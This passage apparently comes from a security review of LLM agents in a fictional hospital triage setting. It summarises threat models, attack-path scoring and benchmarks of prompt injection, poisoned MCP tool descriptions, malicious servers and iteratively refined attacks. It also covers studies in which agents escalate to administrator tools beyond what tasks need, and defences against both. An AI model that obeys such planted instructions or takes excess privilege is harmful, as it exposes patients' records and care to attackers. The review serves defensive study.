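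Nagaraja and Bahsi begin with a list of threats to each component and connection, which they compiled in earlier work. They put each attacker goal at the root of a tree and break it down into the steps that could achieve it. The attacker must complete every branch under an AND node but only one under an OR node. The trees cover three goals: interfering with medical care, leaking patient records, and blocking access to records and decision support.

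They also divide each path into preconditions, execution and final impact. In one example, which closely resembles the guideline server, the precondition is that the assistant uses an outside resource without sanitising its content. In the execution step, an attacker hides an instruction in that resource. The impact is that the model recommends a drug the patient shouldn't take. A poisoned knowledge base depends on the same precondition, a connection that a plain list of threats could easily hide. A control on outside content would therefore address both threats.

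*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment* scores only altered care, multiplying likelihood by impact. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness scores 20 out of 25, corrupted medication advice 16, unauthorised procedures 12, and mixing one patient's information into another's care 9. Nagaraja and Bahsi take each likelihood from the most plausible path alone. The scores are their own judgements for now, and they plan to seek feedback from clinicians and security practitioners.

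The most plausible path to misdiagnosis is direct prompt injection, in which someone types the instruction into the assistant. The score of 20 therefore provides little information about compromised servers, but it does show a gap in the triage example. The model also reads the patient's description of symptoms, and anyone can submit one. This entry point would also reach all 33 if the hospital added it to the graph. A 10% chance that someone exploits it within a year would add another 3.30, as much as the guideline server does.

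### Scoring the paths

The companion paper, by Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, replaces the likelihood grades with part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard for rating software flaws. Each step at the bottom of a tree borrows its values from a comparable published flaw. Its exploitability is

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV is how close the attacker must be to the target (an attack over the internet scores highest), AC is how complex the attack is, PR is what privileges it requires, and UI is whether a user has to do something. Easier attacks get higher values, up to 3.89 in this version of the formula.

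An OR node takes the highest score among its branches because the attacker can choose the easiest one. An AND node takes the lowest because the attacker must meet every requirement, including the hardest. For a precondition followed by an execution step, the path takes the lower of the two scores. Nagaraja and Bahsi add impact only once, at the goal, so the intermediate steps in a long path don't increase it.

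For prompt injection, the paper lists five ways to gain control of what reaches the model. Their scores range from 2.07 for a stolen API key to 3.89 for a user's hijacked computer, and the precondition takes the highest, 3.89. The injection step and the path also score 3.89. Adding 3.60 for the impact on care gives 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5 out of 10.

Many other paths, across all three goals, also score about 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to their assumptions that the attacks are easy to make over a network, that no defences are in place yet, and that each goal has the same impact value. A hospital therefore can't use the scores to judge whether leaked records are worse than altered care, and would have to set its own weights.

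They put more emphasis on how scores change when a defence is added, and on the few shared points, such as logins and tool connections, that many paths pass through. Hardening one of the five ways in has little effect, because the attacker can use another. Hardening all five reduces the prompt-injection path's score from 3.89 to 1.62, while guardrails on the injection step alone reduce it to 2.22.

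One of the scoring rules can make a defence look better than it is. It rates the injection step as complex if most of the ways in are complex, or if there is a tie. Counting ties as complex lowers the estimated risk, though Nagaraja and Bahsi call it conservative. An attacker who has got in by the one easy route doesn't find the next step any harder because the other routes were difficult.

The trees and the graph also tend to find different things. For leaked records, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* describes hijacked sessions, caches shared between users, and patient data that a model memorised in training. A search from the four triage servers would miss memorised data, because extracting it doesn't require compromising a server. The paper puts poisoned knowledge bases and tampered tools under altered care, and leaves the spread of an attack into external systems out of scope. The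 route from the guideline server to other patients' records combines an entry point from one tree with the goal of another. A graph search finds this route without anyone thinking of the combination first.

The triage weights also contain nothing for an outage, though the tree for lost access includes floods of requests, endless loops between agents and tools, and attacks on outside services that the assistant is waiting for. If the agent needs an answer from all four servers to finish, a compromised server can stop triage by not responding, without influencing the model. Giving an outage a weight of 5 would raise the guideline server's direct figure from 0 to 0.50, ahead of messaging at 0.30, scheduling at 0.27 and records at 0.23. The guideline server came last in the credential audit partly because the hospital had left availability off its list.

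### What the health sector's guidance asks for

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026), which is voluntary, advises that an agent allowed to look up a patient's medication list should not hold credentials that let it change orders. It also advises hospitals to define access as narrowly as the target system allows and, where feasible, to issue credentials only when the agent needs them. The triage agent's token on the records server is too broad because it covers patients the agent isn't treating and allows writing as well as reading.

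The Council uses the term "blast radius" to explain why agents need their own rules. A clinician can ignore a bad recommendation from ordinary software, but an agent may query records, change data and send messages before anyone notices a problem. The guide therefore separates what a system can do from how much it may decide alone. An advisory system with tools may be more dangerous than a more autonomous one without them. CyberScoop reported that national cyber agencies list excess privilege first among five categories of agent risk because it lets one compromise do far more damage than a typical software flaw.

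The guide also lists actions that should require a person's approval, including changing a medical record, contacting a patient, opening records beyond the immediate clinical context, and doing anything difficult to reverse. On the route to leaked records, the agent would have to stop for approval before opening another patient's file.

The route to a wrong urgency level is less well covered, because neither assigning an urgency level nor booking an ordinary appointment is on the list by name. If the agent doesn't write the level to the patient's record, the first approval may come when it is ready to send the confirmation. A reviewer who saw only that message would see a normal appointment for next week. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would also need the symptoms and enough clinical training to recognise sepsis in them.

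How often people review the agent's actions also depends on the risk level the hospital assigns it. Under the guide, people should approve every consequential action by a critical-risk agent, and categories of action for a high-risk one. A medium-risk agent may carry out pre-approved routine actions with periodic review. Many hospitals might regard appointment confirmations as routine.

Another part of the guide is more useful against false guidelines. It says hospitals that let a model search a clinical knowledge base should govern that material as strictly as the model itself, with access controls, integrity checks and version management. This is harder when an outside company runs the search, because the hospital may never see the full set of guidelines.

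After an incident, the Council uses "blast radius" to mean which patients the incident may have affected, which clinical decisions relied on the compromised output, and how long the exposure lasted. The triage weights don't include the length of exposure. If the agent assessed 200 patients a day and nobody noticed a false guideline for 30 days, staff would have 6,000 urgency levels to check, so a weight based on harm to one patient could be far too low.

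### Changing one weight and one probability

That possibility is one reason to raise the urgency weight from 6 to 10. Another is that Nagaraja and Bahsi give misdiagnosis the maximum impact score. With the new weight, each server reaches 37 through the agent. The guideline server's expected blast radius rises to 3.70 and the total to 6.29, but the order of the servers stays the same, as it would under any weights while every server reaches every asset. The change does affect which asset the hospital protects first, because the urgency level now ties with writing records for the highest weight.

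The direct-only total stays at 0.45. It would stay there even if the hospital gave the urgency level a weight of 1,000, because none of the servers has a credential for it.

Changing a probability can change the order. Suppose the guideline company shows that its security is excellent and the hospital lowers its estimate for the company's server from 10% to 2%. With the original weights, the server's expected blast radius falls from 3.30 to 0.66, behind scheduling and messaging at 0.99 each. The server ranks first only if its probability is above 3%, so its top rank depends on the hospital's judgement that an outside server is riskier than the hospital's own.

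The gap between the two totals is less sensitive to the figure for the guideline server. With that server at 2%, the total including reach through the agent is 2.97, still more than six times the direct-only total. Even if nobody could compromise the guideline server, the other three would total 2.31, about five times the total from their credentials alone.

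## Experiments: does a compromise cross from one tool to another?

The triage figures that include reach through the agent are based on the assumption that a compromised server can steer the agent every time, a crossing rate of 1. Experiments can measure the rate instead. Researchers plant instructions where an agent will read them, give the agent an ordinary task, and count how often it follows the instructions.

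### What counts as a success

Most researchers publish an "attack success rate", which is not always a crossing rate, because many tests also count attacks that never leave the compromised component. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the attacks a malicious server can make into twelve categories. Several, such as harmful code that runs when the host starts the server, do not depend on the model and so belong to direct reach. Other attacks change only the agent's answer, as the false guideline does in the triage example.

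Researchers also count an attack as successful at different points. One may count it when the model proposes the harmful call, another when the call runs, and a third only when stolen data reaches the attacker's address. Success rates tend to be lower when measured at a later point, because the attack has had more chances to fail.

### A medical-report agent before and after a redesign

In the experiment closest to the triage agent, Kearns (2026, *Why Trust Your Agent?*) attacked an application that writes medical reports, including some on chest X-rays of patients with suspected Covid-19. The patient records were synthetic.

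Kearns compared two designs. In the original, one agent had every tool and received all the data, and a logged-in user could alter the prompt on its way to the server. The redesign divided the work among four agents. One decided which of the others a report needed, one retrieved patient records, one compared the X-ray with similar ones, and one wrote the report. A program outside the models let each agent use only the tools on its own list. The application's server assembled the prompts, and the agents kept no memory between requests. A filter screened the text of each report request.

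In attacks on both designs, the attacker wrote text either into the reference records that the agent retrieves along with similar X-rays or into free-text fields in the patient's file. Kearns ran 20 scenarios for each route, once on each of five small models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. The redesign cut the mean success rate from 31% to 10% for attacks through reference records and from 42% to 25% for attacks through patient-file fields. A third kind of attack, altering the prompt in transit, succeeded 59% of the time against the original design, and the redesign removed that route.

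Both the 10% and the 25% include attacks that didn't need to cross from one tool to another. Of the 35 attacks that succeeded against the redesign, 32 changed the Covid-19 result, which the report-writing agent could do without misusing any tool. Kearns separately counted attacks with a goal outside the report, such as disclosing data or making the agent call a tool it didn't need. These succeeded 26 times out of 120 against the original (21.7%) and 3 times out of 120 against the redesign (2.5%). Those three revealed internal details such as the system prompt or the list of tools, but no patient records.

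In seven attempts, the original agent misused a tool and the redesigned one did not. The logs show that in six of the seven, the redesigned agent's model still tried to make the call but the program blocked it, so the redesign had not made the model any harder to persuade in those cases.

The redesign barely reduced the effect of false clinical information in the data fields, which changed the diagnosis in 23 of 30 attempts before it and 22 of 30 after. Two scenarios written as physicians' notes, each asking for a specific probability of Covid-19, succeeded against every model in both designs. The false sepsis guideline in the triage example would work similarly, because it also appears where the agent expects clinical facts.

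Kearns did not test a malicious MCP server. The tool lists would block any new tool a compromised server added, but Kearns points out that they would miss a change to the description or behaviour of a tool already listed. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and Kearns alone scored them and sorted them by goal after seeing the results. The 25% comes from 100 attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.5% to 34.3%. The real uncertainty is probably larger because the same 20 scenarios ran on all five models.

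### Poisoned descriptions and malicious servers

Other researchers have tested hostile servers directly, though not in a hospital. An early example is MCPTox (Wang and colleagues, 2025), which contains 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real MCP servers and 353 real tools. According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), the 20 agent set-ups tested generally failed, and more capable models were often easier to exploit. The highest attack success rate was 72.8%. But *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) notes that MCPTox counted an attack as successful when the model produced the matching tool call, without confirming that the call ran or did any harm.

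In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran real tools and then inspected the agent's workspace for effects such as changes to sensitive data. They tried 2,000 attack cases of 12 types on ten models, and 40.35% succeeded on average. Instructions in a tool's description worked 20.2% of the time, fake error messages 39.2%, and tool results disguised as user messages 45.7%. The highest rate, 76.5%, was for tools that requested unnecessary information, such as the model's name. This attack raises the overall average but doesn't involve a crossing from one tool to another, because the agent gives the information directly to the malicious tool.

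The rates could vary just as much for a single model. GPT-5 followed 48.9% of the instructions in tool descriptions but only 0.3% of those in tool results that impersonated the user, and an attacker who controls a server can try both.

Two tests from 2026 used stricter checks and produced very different success rates. Liu, Tang and colleagues wrote 32 cases for the MCP-TDP benchmark in *When the Manual Lies* (2026). In each case, a tool's description contains a harmful instruction, such as to read a password file or upload data. They ran each case five times on eight models, all from 2025 or earlier. After each run they checked the sandbox for traces such as new files and server logs, and a person confirmed the result. Average success ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. There is little reason to trust the decimals, because a single failure in 160 runs would lower a simple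 success rate to 99.4%, so 99.7% isn't a possible value.

Liu and colleagues also compared newly added tools with familiar ones whose descriptions an attacker had altered. Attacks through the new tools succeeded 82.8% of the time, and attacks through the familiar ones 95.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents trust familiar tools more. But the two groups also used different cover stories, so the wording may explain some of the gap. In most runs the agent also completed the user's task, so the user had little reason to suspect anything.

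Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, tested four OpenAI models on email, document and cryptocurrency tasks. They counted an attack as successful only if the run broke a defined security rule, for example by sending private email to an attacker, and the messages recorded between agent and servers linked that action to the planted material. Of 2,579 completed runs, 31.9% met both conditions. The rate was 22.6% for poisoned descriptions, 34.5% for malicious servers and 38.7% for instructions hidden in images.

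The 34.5% is probably the closest figure to a crossing rate, because the malicious server had to steer the agent towards a separate, more powerful tool. Attacks with one entry point succeeded 40.5% of the time, compared with 28.5% for attacks that combined several entry points or steps. Hao and Tan think the extra steps gave the attack more chances to fail.

GPT-4o followed poisoned descriptions 99.7% of the time in MCP-TDP and 25.1% of the time in MCP Pitfall Lab. An engineer can therefore infer little from the model alone about how often a compromise crosses between tools, without also knowing the attack, the task and the definition of success.

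Hao and Tan also repaired their test servers, adding lists of permitted recipients and checks on risky inputs. A code checker then found no remaining flaws of the kinds it could detect. In follow-up tests with 36 runs per workflow, attack success fell from 33.3% to 0% for email and from 75% to 50% for cryptocurrency, but rose from 8.3% to 25% for documents. With so few runs, the rise may be chance, but a clean result from the code checker did not guarantee a low crossing rate.

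How tools are connected may also affect how often an attack spreads. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a test called MCPBench, in which attacks spread from one server to another 61.3% of the time through MCP and 19.7% of the time when developers had connected the tools in other ways. The models date from 2024, and the rates apply only to the agents tested.

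### Newer models

Shaikh and Montaruli tested much newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They connected each agent to a legitimate server with five working tools and to a malicious server. They tried 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in 12 frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools). Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.4% against Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% against Amazon's Nova Pro, and was 1.5% against Claude Opus 4.8.

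The 22.9% success rate combines three strengths of evidence. In 64.9% of the successes, the evidence was that the agent had issued the attacker's tool call. In another 23.0%, the agent had contacted the attacker's address. A planted secret reached that address in only the remaining 12.1%, which is about 2.8% of all attempts. The 22.9% therefore does not measure how often data was stolen. The true rate of data theft could be higher than 2.8%, because not every attack was designed to steal a secret.

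None of the frameworks had a deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions, and attacks succeeded at almost the same rate in nine of them, between 23% and 26%. Two others had lower rates because of features that weren't intended as defences against it. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it rejects tools with duplicate names, and AG2's was 4.6% because it restricts how it executes calls. A scanner that searched for suspicious patterns rejected only 20 of the 45 scenarios, and it also rejected 7.2% of harmless descriptions.

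Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes described the planted text as a prompt injection and then sent the data anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description as its reason.

The results for the newest Claude models go against the earlier finding that more capable models are easier to exploit. Progress has been less consistent elsewhere. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one attack based on the wording of a tool's description, agents called the malicious tool an average of 35% of the time with the older models and 17% with the newer ones. In another, the average stayed at 36%. Attacks that exploited the protocol itself still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time.

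In another recent test, attacks succeeded much more often, even against a Claude model. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) ran 3,375 trials on nine models, and on average 64.4% of the attacks succeeded. Attacks that entered through a server or tool succeeded 62.5% of the time on average, and 44.2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.7.

We can't conclude from the figures of 44.2% for Opus 4.7 and 1.5% for Opus 4.8 that Anthropic cut the risk by that much. Birhan and colleagues count the server's own harmful behaviour as well as its text, and an attack can count as successful if the agent only accepts false content. They also had another language model judge 15 of their 25 attack types. When they scored six attacks both by that method and by fixed rules, the success rates differed. A hospital therefore can't choose between the two figures for its own crossing rate based only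 on which model it uses.

### The triage agent with a crossing rate of 25%

For the fictional triage agent, Kearns's 25% figure for injected data fields can serve as a stand-in because it comes from the most similar attack tested. It is also close to the 21.7% for attacks outside the report task in Kearns's original design and to Shaikh and Montaruli's overall 22.9%.

A crossing rate affects only what a compromised server reaches through the agent, so the calculation becomes

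Expected blast radius = probability of compromise × (direct reach + crossing rate × additional reach through the agent)

The guideline server has no direct reach and an additional reach of 33. With a 10% chance of compromise, its expected blast radius is 0.10 × 0.25 × 33, or about 0.83, down from 3.30. The messaging server reaches 5 directly and 28 through the agent, so its expected blast radius is 0.03 × (5 + 0.25 × 28) = 0.36.

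| Server | Own credentials only | Crossing rate 1.5% | Crossing rate 25% | Crossing rate 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 3.30 |
| Records | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Scheduling | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| Messaging | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.74 | 5.61 |

At a crossing rate of 25%, the total falls from 5.61 to 1.74, which is still almost four times the total from credentials alone. The guideline server stays first while the crossing rate is above about 6%, where it ties with messaging at 0.20. Every average in the hostile-server tests is well above 6%, but the rates for the two most resistant models are below it. At the 1.5% that Shaikh and Montaruli measured for Claude Opus 4.8, the guideline server falls to last place and the records server returns to first. The hospital's choice of model could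 therefore change which server it should fix first.

Using a single rate also assumes that a false guideline and a planted command are equally likely to work, but Kearns's results suggest they aren't. In the original design, where one agent had every tool, as the triage agent does, poisoned reference documents changed the diagnosis in 48% of attempts. Applying that rate to the urgency level, which has a weight of 6, and the 21.7% rate to the remaining weight of 27 gives the guideline server 0.10 × (0.48 × 6 + 0.217 × 27) = 0.87, close to the 0.83 from the single rate.

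The corresponding rates in the redesign were 20% and 2.5%, which would lower the figure to 0.19. The urgency level would account for nearly two-thirds of that, up from a third. If a hospital achieved the same improvement, most of the remaining risk from the guideline server would be wrong triage decisions, so checking those decisions would become more valuable than further limiting the agent's tools.

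### Why a measured rate is not an upper bound

Most of these experiments use a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker can revise an attack that fails. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates this revision with an attacking agent that studies each failure and tries again, up to ten times. When the tested agents were given the harmful goals as plain requests, almost all refused. When refined attacks were planted in tools, success rates ranged from 21.1% for the OpenClaw agent running GPT-5.5 to 63.8% for OpenClaw running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In simulated medical services, where an innocent user made the request and someone else planted the attack, the rates ranged from 19.1% to 65.9%.

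Chen and colleagues kept only attacks that had already worked on a practice agent running GPT-5.1, so their success rates are higher than a typical first attempt would achieve. But they did not refine the attacks against each agent they later tested. An attacker who could refine them against the hospital's own agent, or a good copy of it, might succeed more often.

The low rates for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 come from a fixed set of 45 scenarios, most of which use or extend published techniques. Shaikh and Montaruli did not test prompts that a program has optimised into strings no person would write, though other researchers have used such prompts to steal data. They also cite an automated method for poisoning tool descriptions that reached 84.2% in its own tests. These results don't show how the two Claude models would respond to attacks designed for them.

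Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success even if the attack never improves. The published rates describe single attempts, but the triage calculation needs the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once before somebody notices. If each attempt independently has a 25% chance of success, ten attempts all fail about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), so at least one succeeds about 94% of the time. Using 94% as the crossing rate raises the guideline server's expected blast radius to 3.11 and the total to 5.32, almost back to the worst case.

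The guideline server would get far more than ten attempts, because the agent consults it for every patient. With 200 patients a day and a rate of 1.5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success on the first day would be about 95%. Even at 0.4%, the chance would be about 55%.

Those figures depend on the attempts being independent, which they may not be. A model that rejects one wording once may reject it every time, in which case 200 copies are hardly better than one. Varying the wording gives the attacker more chances to succeed. The rate to use for a compromise that lasts several days lies somewhere between the measured rate and 1, but the published experiments don't establish where.

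Repeated attempts also give the hospital more chances to notice the attack. Explicit refusals like those from Claude Opus 4.8 could trigger an alert, and staff could disconnect the guideline server long before the two-hundredth attempt. A false guideline would probably not trigger one.

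## Experiments: excess permission and how to limit it

Once an attack crosses from one tool to another, the harm it can do depends on the permissions behind the agent's tools. Several experiments have found that agents readily use more permission than a task needs.

### Permission granted and permission used

Granted permission is everything a credential or tool allows, and used permission is the part the agent exercises in its ordinary work. The fictional triage agent sees 200 patients a day and opens one record for each. If the hospital holds 300,000 records, the agent opens less than 0.1% of them a day, but its token works on all of them. An attacker who steers the agent doesn't have to keep to its ordinary work, so the blast radius includes all 300,000 records.

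The permissions an agent does use matter for other reasons. An agent's own mistakes do more damage when it makes them with a powerful tool, and whatever it reads enters its context, where an attacker can reach it through a planted instruction. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that answers a question about a calendar. A tool that reads only the calendar would be enough, but a tool for the whole workspace also works, and it opens emails and files too.

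### Choosing the stronger tool

Yang and colleagues built ToolPrivBench to measure how often agents choose tools with more privilege than a task needs. It has 544 simulated scenarios in eight domains: business, coding, databases, education, government, healthcare, infrastructure and media. Each scenario has one task and six tools, three with lower privilege and three with higher. The higher-privilege tools go beyond the task in one of five ways: they use administrator authority, affect more people or systems than the user intended, make a lasting change where a temporary one would do, bypass a safety check, or expose extra data.

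Each of the six tools can complete the task alone. If a weaker tool couldn't, choosing a stronger one might be sensible. Yang and colleagues had two language models judge every tool from its description and kept only the tools that both rated fully sufficient. Two people with experience in AI safety then removed scenarios in which a weaker tool could not fully do the job.

The first call to each weaker tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call to the same tool succeeds. The stronger tools work immediately. The agent has five turns. A scenario counts as over-privileged if the agent uses a stronger tool before trying every weaker one.

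Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. In one case, a user asked an agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The advisers' enrolment tool returned an error and a request to retry. The agent switched to an administrator's tool that forces the enrolment without the usual checks, although two other ordinary enrolment tools were available.

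Errors caused most of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool at the outset in 5 scenarios, after one weaker tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35. Nobody was attacking these agents, but a compromised server could deliberately return the same errors to push an agent towards a stronger tool. This would require no planted instruction, so a filter that looks for one would find nothing.

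Yang and colleagues suggest that models are more careful in healthcare because of their safety training. GPT-5.2's rate of 3.1% in healthcare fits that explanation, but Qwen3-8B's rate there was 64.6%, almost the same as its overall rate.

The benchmark also misses many unnecessary escalations because it stops counting them once the agent has tried each weaker tool once, even though a retry would have worked. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models and counted the later escalations too. Kimi K2.5 escalated early in 18.0% of scenarios but used a stronger tool at some point in 87.3%.

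Most early-escalation rates in the rerun were similar to the original ones, but Llama-3.1-8B's was 12.9%, compared with 55.9% in the original. How researchers run a model can evidently change the rate a great deal, so a single published rate is weak evidence about any particular deployment.

### When the broader tool is more convenient

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on email, online shopping and file management. The models only name their choices, so no tool fails. In the first task, a model picks one of 20 skills for a request. In the second, it receives a skill, reads the full document that describes the skill's limits, and picks tools from a list of 56 or 62. Skills and tools have five privilege levels, which the models can't see.

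In the first task, failure rates ranged from 35.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 52.7% for GPT-5.4. In nearly every failure, the model chose a more powerful skill than necessary. The rates were 3.3% to 16.7% when the request made the required authority fairly explicit, and 75.3% to 87.3% when its wording suggested a wider scope than the task needed. Some of the failures on broadly worded requests are debatable, since the person may want a broad result.

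In the second task, failure rates ranged from 45.2% to 66.6%. They reached 75.0% to 97.8% when a broader tool needed fewer inputs than a narrow one, for example because it didn't require a folder name. For requests near the edge of what the skill allowed, failure rates were 71.1% to 96.0%, even though the models had been given the limits. According to the benchmark paper, software outside the model has to enforce such limits.

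Those figures overstate the use of dangerous tools. A choice counts as over-privileged if it includes any tool outside the smallest sufficient set, even a harmless one. Empty or unreadable answers also count as failures. GPT-5.4 has the highest failure rate, 66.6%, but the lowest over-privilege rate, 43.8%, because it often gave no usable answer.

In the results from Li, Yu and colleagues, 17% to 29% of answers, depending on the model, are neither exact matches nor counted as failures. By the benchmark's definitions, the model chose too little in these cases to complete the request. This seems to contradict their statement that models almost never fail by being too cautious.

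Claude Sonnet 4.6's results varied widely between tests. It chose the stronger option in about 40% of FORTIS's skill choices, but escalated early in only 2.6% of ToolPrivBench scenarios. ToolPrivBench separates ordinary tools from ones that plainly override something, while FORTIS's options overlap and the broader one is often easier to use. A hospital's tools could resemble those in either test.

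### Telling the agent which tools are powerful

Parkinson and colleagues also tested whether agents would choose tools better if they knew how powerful each one was. They added a label to every tool description giving the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. They compared this with a system-prompt instruction to use the least privilege necessary and to retry at the same level after an error. They also tested the label and instruction together, and a control label that gave only the tool's typical response time. The agent could ignore the labels and the instruction.

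The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large model, show the general pattern:

| What the agent received | Stronger tool used early | Stronger tool used at any point | Task completed | Completed without a stronger tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Response-time label | 42.5% | 78.7% | 98.2% | 19.5% |
| Privilege label | 19.1% | 73.0% | 94.5% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 93.0% | 39.5% |
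| Privilege label and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 90.4% | 51.1% |

The privilege label halved early escalation, but the agent usually tried the other weaker tools and then escalated anyway. On DeepSeek-v3.2, the label cut early escalation from 18.6% to 5.7%, while the share of scenarios in which the agent ever used a stronger tool rose from 62.9% to 71.3%. The instruction prevented more escalation, probably because it told the agent to retry.

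With both the label and the instruction, seven of the eight models completed more tasks without using a stronger tool. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B. The label alone cut its completion rate from 82.0% to 45.2%, largely because the model called nonexistent tools in 296 scenarios, up from 96 without the label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of tasks even with no label or instruction. It typically tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, which is safe but leaves the task unfinished.

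The costs in these labels perfectly separated the weaker tools from the stronger ones in every scenario, which is better than a real deployment could expect. In a smaller test on two Qwen models, most of the benefit remained when Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers. This suggests that the method can tolerate accidental errors, but also that a model may follow a false label. A server that writes its own label could give a dangerous tool a low cost, so the labels have to come from someone the agent's owner trusts.

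### Training the model to prefer weaker tools

Yang and colleagues tried changing the model itself. They first trained three small Qwen models on 1,994 examples of an agent comparing permissions and retrying after temporary errors. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a numerical reward, on 1,199 more tasks. A model earned 1 point for finishing with only weaker tools, lost 1 point for escalating to a stronger tool before trying all the weaker ones, and earned 0.3 points for escalating after trying them all.

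After training, Qwen3-8B's rate of early escalation fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and the other two models ended at 39.7% and 18.9%. To check whether training weakened other abilities, Yang and colleagues tested general knowledge, mathematics and tool selection, and no score fell by more than 3.3 points. They didn't report how many agent tasks the models completed before and after training.

Some of the improvement may come from the model delaying escalation, because the 27.0% excludes escalation after every weaker tool has failed once, and the training gives a small reward for that. When Parkinson and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen3-8B both the label and the instruction, its early escalation fell to 16.2%, but it still used a stronger tool at some point in 63.4% of scenarios.

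Ordinary safety training is a poor way to limit excess permission. Yang and colleagues tested AgentAlign, a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmfulness score on a separate safety test from 41.9% to 6.7%, but early escalation rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing a harmful request and choosing the narrower of two legitimate tools appear to be different skills.

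Even perfect training of this kind would leave the worst-case blast radius unchanged, because the agent keeps every tool and credential. Such training could reduce accidents, but the scenarios contained no attacker, so whether it also makes a model less likely to follow a planted instruction is unknown.

### Hiding tools until the agent needs them

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, instead hide tools from the agent. In their method, risk-aware causal gating, every tool has a written contract that lists the facts it needs, the facts it produces, its risk level, and any authorisation it requires. A program outside the model uses the contracts to find a route from the current state to the user's goal and shows the agent only the tools for the next step. It hides a risky tool until the required authorisation is in place.

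If a user asks for a summary of an email, the tool for sending email stays hidden from the agent. If the user asks for a reply, the tool appears only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If no trusted step can give authorisation, the program stops and asks for help.

The program chooses the route with the lowest score:

Score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The operator sets λ, the weight on risk. At λ = 2, one high-risk tool counts as much as eight extra steps, so the program will choose a much longer route to avoid it.

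Iyer and Babu tested the method on 182 simulated tasks with a registry of 100 tools. The agent could see 26 medium- or high-risk tools at every step without filtering, and an average of 0.18 with gating. They also attacked an artificial agent that obeyed every planted instruction if the necessary tool was visible. All the attacks succeeded without filtering, and 25% succeeded when a filter showed only the tools for the next step but ignored their risk. None succeeded with gating, and the agent still completed every task.

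The setting of λ affects how many tasks are completed. At 0.5, a high-risk tool counts as only two extra steps, so the program sometimes picked a dangerous shortcut, which the authorisation rule then blocked. This preserved security, but half the tasks that needed an authorised action failed, and overall completion fell to 89%.

Seven commercial and open models matched the artificial agent's results, 25% with the simpler filter and 0% with gating, and completed every authorised task. Identical results from such different models suggest that the test measured the filter more than the models. The 25% is 20 of the 80 attack tasks, which Iyer and Babu wrote to contain a dangerous shortcut. They haven't yet tried the method on an independent benchmark.

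Gating also works only if the attacker can't forge an authorisation. When Iyer and Babu let planted text forge one, the attack success rate returned to 25%. Their contracts seem lenient, because reading an email can establish that the agent may delete it, on the assumption that the approval came from verified metadata or the user. A real system would need a way to check that it did.

Gating would hide the messaging tool while the triage agent reads a guideline. But the agent needs that tool later to notify the patient, when the guideline's text may still be in its context. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that gating doesn't prevent misuse of a tool after legitimate authorisation. The hospital would still need to restrict the recipient and content of each message. Gating also doesn't reduce direct reach, because a compromised records server keeps its token regardless of which tools the agent can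 see.

### Enforcing limits outside the model

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) reduces the direct reach of servers on the user's own machine with a system modelled on Android's app permissions. Each MCP server gets a manifest that lists the files, network addresses and secrets it may use. A separate program runs the server and blocks access to everything else, so the server's code does not need to change.

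One example is a malicious "Google Maps" server whose code secretly replaces Google's address with the attacker's. A scanner may miss the substitution because the code assembles the address from numbers. A manifest that permits connections only to Google would block the request even if nobody had noticed the malicious code.

Writing manifests by hand for thousands of servers would be slow, so Bühler and colleagues generated them automatically from source code. They collected 296 popular servers and sent 96 manifests to the developers. Those who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes. In tests with several malicious servers, the system blocked most threats and added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds.

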